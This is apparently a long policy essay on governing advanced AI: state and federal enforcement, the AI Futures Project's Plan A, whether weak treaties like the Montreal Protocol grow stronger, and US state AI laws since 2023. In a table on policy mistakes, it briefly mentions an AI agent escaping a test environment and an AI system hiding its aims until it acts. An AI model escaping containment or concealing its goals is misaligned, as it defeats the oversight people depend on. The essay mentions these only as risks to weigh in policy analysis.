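State attorneys general already do much of the enforcement against AI companies, and most have no technical staff to examine the products. Asterisk suggests a federally funded network of experts to help them, run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but says this would need a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one chamber of Congress. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both chambers and picked up attorney general offices in five states, according to Lau and colleagues, but Trump is still president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI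 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain.

Housing the network at the FTC also looks risky. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trump ordered several agencies, including the FTC, to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. A network meant to survive a hostile administration would depend on an agency which that administration had already directed against the states. The states could instead pay for a shared team themselves, which would probably be smaller but which no president could close.

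### Fast action and lasting authority

In the summer of 2026 the executive branch acted much faster than Congress. Lau and colleagues report that in June, the month of the export controls on Anthropic, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. They also report that in July the White House announced a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI systems discover. In Congress, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act split it into 11 bills because the full draft could have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

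Executive action can end quickly. The export controls were gone by the end of June, and the companies that give CAISI early access could stop doing so. A president can also misuse power over AI companies. Asterisk cites the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list and suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their main safeguard is oversight of the agencies by Congress and the White House, which helps little if the White House is the source of the danger.

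Weakening the state as much as possible would also be unsafe. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that advanced AI could give governments too much power through surveillance, or leave them with too little authority over private groups that have powerful AI.

Distributing the power to start an action slows a government less than distributing the power to block one. If a state, a court and a congressional committee can each open a case, a hostile president can't easily stop them all, and a competent regulator loses little time. If all of them must approve a decision, good policy will be slow. The 180-day rule distributes the power to start an action, since the court route opens only if the department fails to make the decision itself. Congress could use the same pattern elsewhere. For example, it could let state attorneys general enforce a federal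 incident reporting law if the federal regulator takes no action within 60 days.

Distributing authority wouldn't work for every decision. Fifty states can't each negotiate with China, and several authorities giving a data centre contradictory orders in an emergency could make things worse. Those tasks need a single authority, usually the president. Distributing authority therefore protects domestic rules more than it protects an international slowdown or halt, which a new president could still abandon.

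### When trial and error works

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, thinks Plan A tries to decide too much in advance. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project quotes him at length. Krier says good government strategies usually leave many options open, while Plan A leaves little room for necessary trial and error. He also fears that tools such as network taps in data centres would help a repressive state. He would mostly let societies muddle through, with early precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. He argues that developers have learned a lot by building new models, and that the world would be far worse off if they had paused at GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

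The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of this approach in his 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". He argued that officials can't list every possible policy and rank them by agreed values, because they know too little and people disagree about what they want. Officials do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one, and adjust it. People with different aims can often agree on a small step, and if that step is a mistake, the next one can correct it.

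The AI Futures Project accepts that events will not follow its scenario. It compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which the planners needed to coordinate the effort even though they knew the plans would change in practice. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues, against keeping options open, that a government has to know what it is aiming for before it can react well.

The project's main reply to Krier is that Plan A would allow more trial and error than a race. Companies in a race might have only a few months to try different ways of making AI safe, while the slowdown would give them about ten years. If it takes six months to notice, understand and fix a mistake in a safety rule, a two-week intelligence explosion would leave no time for corrections, a one-year explosion would leave time for two, and a ten-year slowdown would leave time for 20.

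The project is right on this point. Lindblom's method works best when the world changes slowly enough that policymakers can use last year's results to help set next year's policy. When AI improves very quickly, leaving the rules alone can change the world as much as a large reform would.

Krier's objection is stronger against particular parts of Plan A. A commenter on the reply points out that compulsory transparency is a very large change to make at the start. It would also be hard to undo, because published methods stay public. A member of the project answers that Plan A could work with less than total transparency. This makes the plan easier to revise.

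On state power, the project replies that the US government can already look inside data centres and block the release of models. Another commenter points out that a president who uses these powers loses political support and that courts may overrule him. The lawsuit over the June export controls suggests this constraint is real. A treaty that made such powers routine would weaken the constraint unless the treaty also limited how governments could use them.

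Trial and error works when people can notice mistakes early and undo them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) describes a case where neither condition held. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. They discovered their error only when the bomb went off and yielded 15 megatons. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious levels of radiation.

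AI policy involves mistakes of both kinds.

| Mistake | Would it show early? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting threshold that misses important models | Probably, if experts outside the rule are watching | Yes, by changing the threshold |
| A test environment that an AI agent can escape | Often, as in the Hugging Face break-in | Usually, while agents can do only limited damage |
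| Publishing a dangerous training method | Perhaps | No |
| Giving great power to an AI system that hides its aims | Perhaps not until it acts | Perhaps not |
| Letting compute accumulate under a slowdown that later collapses | Yes, because large data centres are visible | Only by destroying or disabling the chips |

Muddling through suits the cases in the first two rows. Government capacity can also make some mistakes visible sooner, for example through better tests for hidden aims. But it can't make a published method secret again, so governments need to decide about irreversible steps before anyone takes them, even if they leave all other decisions open.

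The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock favour could help here. They take effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could decide now that if AI systems became able to do most of a company's research, the company would need a permit to let them run that research. Companies would face no new limit today, and officials would not have to invent one in a crisis. Agreeing that the event had happened would be difficult, because a company would have a strong reason to deny it and tests might miss it. The rule would work better if it also took effect when a company refused to let outside experts check.

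## Whether weak treaties become strong ones

Supporters of a weak agreement often hope that governments will strengthen it later. No AI treaty is old enough to test that hope, but governments have been signing weak agreements about other dangers since at least the 1960s. Some became much stronger, while others stalled or fell apart.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces its original text.

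The first limits were weak. Richer countries had to hold their use of five CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level in 1993 and 50 percent in 1998. They only had to freeze their use of halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so even full compliance would have slowed their build-up without ending it.

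Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs before the first cut took effect. In London in 1990 they agreed that richer countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Under the original text, those countries could still have used 80 percent of the 1986 amount in 1996. Developing countries had to stop by 2010. The treaty also came to cover more chemicals. The amended text, in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), has extra articles on methyl bromide, which farmers used as a pesticide, and on two families of CFC substitutes.

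The 1987 text made later changes easier. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. Members could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided it represented half of the members' consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after members received notice.

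Adding a new chemical was slower because, as the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains, an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), adopted at a meeting in September 1997, took effect in under nine months, while the amendment from the same meeting took more than two years.

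The treaty also provided that the 50 percent cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the members, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Keeping the cut required no further vote, so only governments that wanted a looser treaty had to assemble a large majority.

Countries gained little by staying out. The treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of it taking effect, and it also provided for later bans on products containing CFCs. Non-members could escape these bans by proving they followed the rules anyway. A country that joined late had to accept whatever limits applied by then, so it couldn't wait for others to act and then join on easier terms.

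Trade bans alone did not bring in the largest developing countries. Neither China nor India is in the list of ratifications the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in March 1990. Under the original text, members promised only to "facilitate" aid for poorer members. In London, richer countries created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, starting with $160 million over three years and rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

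The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This required most of the big users to join, but no single small country could delay it. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

Industry also went from opposing limits to supporting them. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company that has invested in a substitute has a reason to support strict limits on the old product, because those limits create customers for the new one.

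### Nuclear testing

In the 1950s and early 1960s, nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found traces of it in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on all tests but couldn't agree on inspections. By 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

They settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to slow the arms race, because its members moved their tests underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground, most of them after 1963.

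The next steps were slow. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990. In January 1991 members of the partial ban met to consider extending it to underground tests. The 1963 text gave each of the three founders a veto over amendments, and the United States made clear that it would use its veto.

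Governments agreed on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them haven't. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The comprehensive ban has probably still done some good. Its members have built more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's tests. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country that openly carried out nuclear tests. This can't be entirely due to the treaty, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed.

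### START and the Iran deal

American and Soviet limits on nuclear weapons also started weak. The first agreement, in 1972, mostly froze the number of missile launchers. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, and New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The two treaties counted warheads differently, but the reductions were still very large.

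For about 40 years, this looked like a successful ratchet. But New START had a term of only ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries had no procedure like Montreal's for replacing old limits with new ones. They had to negotiate each new treaty from scratch, and the American president then had to find 67 votes in the Senate.

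The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was fairly strict from the start. Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, agreed to enrich only to 3.67 percent and let in inspectors, while other countries lifted sanctions. The main terms took effect in January 2016. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

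The Iran nuclear deal failed because the United States no longer wanted it, and better inspection would not have changed that. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could withdraw simply by announcing it. Most American sanctions on direct trade with Iran had stayed in place, so few American companies had a reason to defend the deal. Boeing, which had agreed to sell Iran 80 aircraft, was an exception. Some of Iran's main obligations were also due to end after 10 or 15 years, so critics could argue that the deal only postponed the problem.

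### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change started with binding targets for industrialised countries only. They had to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, while developing countries, including China, had no limits. The protocol could enter into force only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

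That condition gave Russia great bargaining power. The United States, which had 36 percent of the group's emissions, refused to ratify. Russia had 17 percent, so without either country the others could reach only 47 percent. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Kyoto took effect more than seven years after its adoption.

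The Kyoto Protocol then failed to become stronger. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus a further 30 percent, in the next period. Canada, which was far off its target, withdrew instead. In 2012 governments agreed on a second round of targets, but the amendment that set them entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own climate target. Governments submit a new target every five years, and each is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. They face no penalty for failing to raise a target or meet it. The agreement took effect in under a year, and nearly every country joined. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement has continued without it.

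The Paris Agreement has become a little stronger. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Some of that improvement probably comes from cheaper solar and wind power, which countries might have bought anyway. Paris works much better than Kyoto did when some countries don't take part, but it becomes stronger only if each government chooses to do more.

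### How an early policy can prepare for a stronger one

Climate policy researchers have tried to explain why weak measures sometimes lead to strong ones. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) observes that California and the European Union supported clean technology in other ways before adopting the carbon pricing that economists generally favor. That support lowered the technology's cost and created companies that would benefit from stricter climate policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term for a process in which a growing clean industry supports stronger policies that help it grow further.

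Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, work out the idea in more detail; a journal version, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, followed in 2018. They describe four barriers to strict policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and free riding by other countries. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers. In their model, the barrier that allows the least sets the limit. If *B*₁ to *B*₄ are the strictest policies that each barrier would allow, the strictest policy a government can adopt is

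*S* = min(*B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃, *B*₄)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy's strictness is limited to 30 by costs, 50 by opposition, 60 by institutions and 80 by free riding. The government can reach only 30. If subsidies make clean technology cheaper and raise the cost limit to 70, the government can reach 50, the limit set by opposition. If it instead builds a better agency and raises the institutional limit to 90, it can still reach only 30 because the cost limit hasn't changed.

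Supporters of modest AI laws often say that such a law would build an agency that later laws could use. This would make a stronger law easier to pass only if the lack of an agency is what prevents it. If legislators oppose a stronger law because they worry about losing to China, the agency will change little until something reduces that worry.

Germany's experience fits the model fairly well. In 2000, solar power there needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Pahle and colleagues report that the government guaranteed producers a fixed price, partly to bring costs down, and that costs eventually fell nearly to those of fossil fuels. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20 to 30 percent, then added a target of at least 80 percent for 2050. In California, green businesses that had grown under earlier policies helped defeat a 2010 ballot initiative against the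 state's climate law.

Some evidence also comes from a larger group of countries. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing.

But an easier start may not make the harder steps that follow any smaller. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* uses a computer model to compare two American strategies, one that begins with subsidies and one that begins with penalties. To reach the same long-term emissions, the government that starts with subsidies still needs penalties of a similar size later, though the subsidies might make those penalties easier to pass.

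### How a first step can block the next one

A weak measure may satisfy the people who were demanding a strong one. The partial test ban is the clearest example among these treaties. Many people had campaigned against testing because of fallout, and underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, produced very little of it. The arms race continued, but it no longer put radioactive material in children's milk, and the campaign lost much of its force.

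Early measures can also give opponents time and reasons to organize. German electricity customers paid for renewable energy through a surcharge, which rose by 47 percent between 2012 and 2013. Both the public and companies that used a lot of electricity complained. By 2016 the government had fully or partly exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's power. Pahle and colleagues note that these exemptions probably kept the policy in place. The exemptions also created a group of companies that would lose money if a later government ended the special treatment.

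*Phases of fossil fuel decline* suggests that the main danger at first is that the existing system persists. Once the system starts to shrink, the main danger is that companies and workers who depend on it fight back. A first step that passes easily may therefore be followed by a harder one, because opponents may not yet have felt any loss.

A poor design can also become permanent. Meckling and colleagues warn that early climate policies can lock in particular technologies and give some companies excessive profits, which those companies then defend. Even the Montreal Protocol had a version of this problem. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not add HFCs to the treaty until 2016. They could correct the mistake because the treaty was still in force and they knew how to add a chemical,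 but the correction took almost three decades.

An AI law could lock in a poor design in a similar way. If Congress required audits that were easy to pass, auditors would gain customers and AI companies would gain certificates, so both might resist stricter audits.

### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the ratchet, the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1979 experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

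Dickens considers a 1983 meta-analysis of this effect by Beaman and colleagues the most rigorous relevant research, though he doesn't think the standard is high. It combined the results of many studies and found mixed evidence, with some effects in the wrong direction. Another meta-analysis from the same period, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that would mean about 58 percent of those who had first received a small request agreed, compared with 42 percent of the rest.

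A more recent paper, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), estimates a somewhat larger effect for requests to help others: 0.44 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.35 for a correlation of 0.17. It also finds that people become slightly more likely to do something bad after doing something good, an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. This is called *moral licensing*, and it resembles the worry that legislators who have passed one AI law will feel free to ignore the subject. Other researchers have argued that earlier estimates of moral licensing were too high because journals prefer to publish positive results, and that the true effect in those studies might be zero.

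We can't infer much about legislatures from this evidence. One explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that people who help once start to see themselves as helpful, but a legislature doesn't have a self-image in this sense. Its members also change. A senator who votes on a strong AI law in 2029 may not have been in office for the weak one, or may have voted against it. Legislators can face paid lobbying against a stronger law, while participants in the blood drive experiment faced no such opposition to giving blood. The 1984 study found that the effect depended on whether people received an incentive for the first request, which matters because legislators trade votes for other things they want.

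The experiments give a small reason to expect that an individual official who has supported one safety measure will be open to another. That might matter in a committee with a few undecided members, but it's much too weak to justify a treaty that would otherwise do nothing.

### Did the weak measure cause the strong one?

A strong measure can follow a weak one that did nothing to bring it about. Suppose public concern about a danger rises by one point a year, and governments pass a weak law when it reaches 3 and a strong law when it reaches 8. Every country where concern keeps rising will pass a weak law and, five years later, a strong one. Anyone studying these countries will find that a weak law came before every strong one, although the weak laws had no effect on the strong ones.

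The same problem affects the evidence against weak measures. If public concern stops rising at 5, the country will have a weak law and never get a strong one. The weak law may then seem to have satisfied the public, even though a strong law would never have passed anyway. The nuclear test ban may partly be an example, since fear of nuclear war was unusually high after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and might have faded without any treaty.

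Pahle and colleagues set a higher standard for showing that an early policy helped. Researchers have to identify a barrier, explain how the policy lowered it, and show that this led to a stricter policy. They admit that this is very hard. The pattern that Linsenmeier and colleagues found is consistent with this theory, but rising concern could produce it too.

The Montreal Protocol partly meets this standard. Scientific evidence would have increased the pressure on governments even without a treaty. In March 1988, before the treaty took effect, an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. DuPont's announcement came days later. Governments took another 27 months to agree on a complete phase-out, only slightly less than the 30 months between the Vienna convention and the Montreal meeting. So it isn't clear that the treaty made the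 first big change faster.

The treaty's influence is easier to see in what followed. Only two years later, governments moved the phase-out forward from 2000 to 1996 through the adjustment procedure, without waiting for each country to ratify the change. China and India joined soon after the fund was created. The treaty probably turned rising concern into strict rules faster than new negotiations would have, and it probably would have grown much less if the science had been reassuring.

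These half-dozen famous cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often weak treaties become strong. People study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and the Iran deal because it failed dramatically, but many agreements that stayed weak and harmless are too dull to attract much attention.

### Designs that let an agreement grow

The agreements differed in how their members could strengthen them, and in what a country gave up if it stayed out or left.

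| Agreement | How members could strengthen it | What a country faced if it stayed out or left | Fixed end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Vote that binds all members, for chemicals already covered | Trade bans | None |
| Partial test ban | Amendment, with a veto for each of the three founders | No penalty | None |
| New START | New treaty | Loss of limits and inspections on the other side | Ten years, with one extension of up to five |
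| Iran deal | New negotiations | Return of sanctions for Iran, no penalty for the US | Main limits lasted 10 to 15 years |
| Kyoto | Amendment that three-quarters of members had to ratify | No penalty | First targets ended in 2012 |
| Paris | Each country sets a stricter target for itself | No penalty | None |

Only the Montreal Protocol both let a majority tighten its limits for everyone and penalized countries that stayed out. One success can't prove that these features caused the treaty's growth, especially since CFCs were easier to replace than coal or nuclear weapons. But there are fairly strong reasons to think they helped. Kyoto and the comprehensive test ban both spent years waiting for ratification, whereas the 1992 decision to bring forward the CFC phase-out didn't need to be ratified.

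A rule for when a treaty takes effect needs particular care in AI because so few countries matter. The United States holds 80 percent of the world's compute and China 8 percent, according to figures that Forethought takes from *AI 2040*. A treaty that copied Montreal's rule, with eleven countries and two-thirds of world compute, could therefore take effect without China. The threshold would have to be above 92 percent to guarantee that both had joined, and it would need updating as the shares changed. Naming the two countries in the rule would be simpler. The comprehensive test ban shows the danger of naming 44 countries, but an agreement that depends on the United States and China can hardly avoid naming them.

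Copying the Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be harder. If votes had to represent half of the world's compute, the United States could block any change and China could block none, so China would never accept the rule. If each had a veto, either could prevent any improvement, as one government can under the partial test ban. Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing future limits into the original treaty and requiring both governments to agree before loosening them. Montreal's 50 percent cut was similar, since it went ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it.

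Plan A would need this default more than most treaties, because its ceiling on AI capability is meant to rise over time. The ceiling would stay where it was until both governments agreed to raise it, so a disagreement would only delay increases. If it instead rose automatically unless both agreed to hold it, one careless government could keep it rising by refusing to agree.

### How far AI shares Montreal's conditions

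Trade measures could be even more effective in AI than they were for CFCs, because far fewer countries can make the most advanced chips than could make CFCs. An agreement that included the United States and its main allies could deny chips to countries that stayed out. But smuggling would weaken that threat, and China is building its own chip industry.

Winning over industry would be harder. DuPont could make money from a new coolant, but a leading AI company has no comparable substitute to sell in place of more capable AI. Some companies would benefit from an agreement, such as those that make verification equipment or audit models, but they are much smaller than OpenAI or Nvidia. Plan A creates more potential supporters than a halt because AI companies would keep improving and selling their products. Under a halt, they could still sell existing models, which would give them some reason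 to comply but little reason to ask for stricter rules.

Ozone scientists also had instruments on the ground and on satellites that could show whether the ozone layer was thinning, and governments learned to trust those measurements. AI researchers can measure what a model does in a test, but nobody has an equally convincing measure of how close the world is to losing control of AI. Expert panels would still be worth including in an agreement, but their reports would probably cause more argument than the ozone panels' did, so negotiators shouldn't make every stricter limit depend on expert consensus.

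Probably the biggest difference is that the ozone layer could survive several years of weak limits while governments strengthened them, whereas an intelligence explosion might not leave governments that much time. If Kokotajlo is right that AI systems will probably be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028, governments would have about two years to strengthen a treaty signed in January 2027. Two years after its adoption, the Montreal Protocol had been in force for less than nine months, and its only active limit was a freeze at 1986 levels. Its first planned cut came almost six years after adoption. An AI treaty on the same schedule would not tighten its limits until late 2032.

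If Kokotajlo's estimate is seven years too early, governments would have about nine years to strengthen the same treaty. That is slightly longer than they took, after adopting the Montreal Protocol, to strengthen it and end most CFC use in richer countries. The value of a weak treaty as a first step therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress. Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably accept weak limits with a good procedure for tightening them, but anyone who expects fast progress should want strict limits from the start, or at least weak ones that tighten automatically.

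Governments sometimes skip the early steps, but Pahle and colleagues cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's view that chances to jump from one path to another are rare. Astral Codex Ten makes a related argument for publishing Plan A now, citing Milton Friedman's claim that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

Preparing for a jump to stricter limits takes much of the same work as starting with a weak treaty. Negotiators could attach these limits to a weak US-China agreement as an annex, with the inspection rules already written, and let the two leaders activate it by signing a single page. American negotiators would need to get the Senate's consent to the annex in advance, because a crisis might not last long enough for them to win 67 votes.

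## Whether AI rules have grown stronger or weaker since 2023

Rules for advanced AI have had about three and a half years to grow or fail, while the treaties on ozone and nuclear testing had decades. In mid-2023 the leading American developers had made some promises to the White House, but no American law dealt specifically with the dangers of their most capable models. By December 2026 three states had such laws. Over the same period, a president cancelled the main federal order on AI, the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act, and Anthropic dropped its strictest promise.

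### From company policies to state laws

The clearest strengthening of AI rules began with companies' own policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year, and 16 companies promised to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

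SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, to be able to shut a model down completely, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the final vote, Wiener weakened the bill by removing a proposed state agency for advanced AI and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed it anyway, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

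That veto led fairly directly to SB 53. When Newsom announced it, he also asked a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI. Their June 2025 report supported transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 had started that year as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added publication and reporting duties that drew on the report, which made the bill hard for Newsom to dismiss because he had asked for the advice.

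The attempt to pass SB 1047 probably helped SB 53, but it's much less clear that Newsom's veto did. If he had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law a year earlier, with yearly audits from January 2026. The bill's failure looks helpful only if the alternative is that nobody proposed it, or that it became law and provoked Congress into overriding it.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost important provisions on the way to their final form.

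| Law | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | No outside audits |
| RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| RAISE Act | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| RAISE Act | In force 90 days after signature | In force from January 2027 |

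New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. The revised act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways, such as requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creating a state office to oversee them.

Illinois then adopted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits from 2028, whereas the discarded California draft would have started them in 2030. This is the best American evidence of a ratchet, because a later law was stronger on the same point where an earlier one had been weakened. The earlier laws may have made the audits easier to accept, since auditors need a published framework to check a company against, and the leading companies already had to write one.

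AI rules have so far done much more to make companies adopt and keep safety frameworks than to stop them from weakening those frameworks. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, Anthropic removed that promise and no longer committed to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The law allowed this. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker.

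### Rules that governments withdrew or postponed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order lasted less than 15 months. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes its repeal as part of a wider change in early 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February, and both later dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March. Texas passed its own law in June, after legislators removed every reference to high-risk systems.

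Some of the order's contents survived after it lost all legal force. The American institute continued under its new name, CAISI. California and New York adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, did too. The order therefore still had some enabling value, because a legislator who wants to define an advanced model can now copy a figure that companies and officials already know.

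Executive policy on chips has also changed direction twice without needing a vote in Congress. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. On 16 November the department tightened controls with a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

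The European Union retreated more slowly and only partially. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. Technical standards were late, and companies complained that they couldn't prepare without them. In July 2026, the EU postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

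That delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it may seem, because it reduced protection for job applicants more than it loosened the rules on companies trying to build superintelligence. "High-risk" in the AI Act mostly means systems that help decide who gets things like a job, a loan or a place at a school. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including safety duties for the most capable models. These duties had applied since August 2025.

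Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI did worse. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

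### Attempts to override state laws

After the Senate refused in July 2025 to block state AI laws, the Trump administration tried to weaken those laws without Congress. Its December 2025 order against "onerous" state laws created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge them in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with such laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws.

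None of these steps could repeal a state law. A court would have to strike it down or Congress would have to override it, and EPIC argues that the president and the commission have no such power. But the pressure could still change what legislators were willing to pass. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the senate.

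The result in Utah may not last, because the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring the proposal back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator in June with 69.5 percent of the vote. Lobbying failed in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

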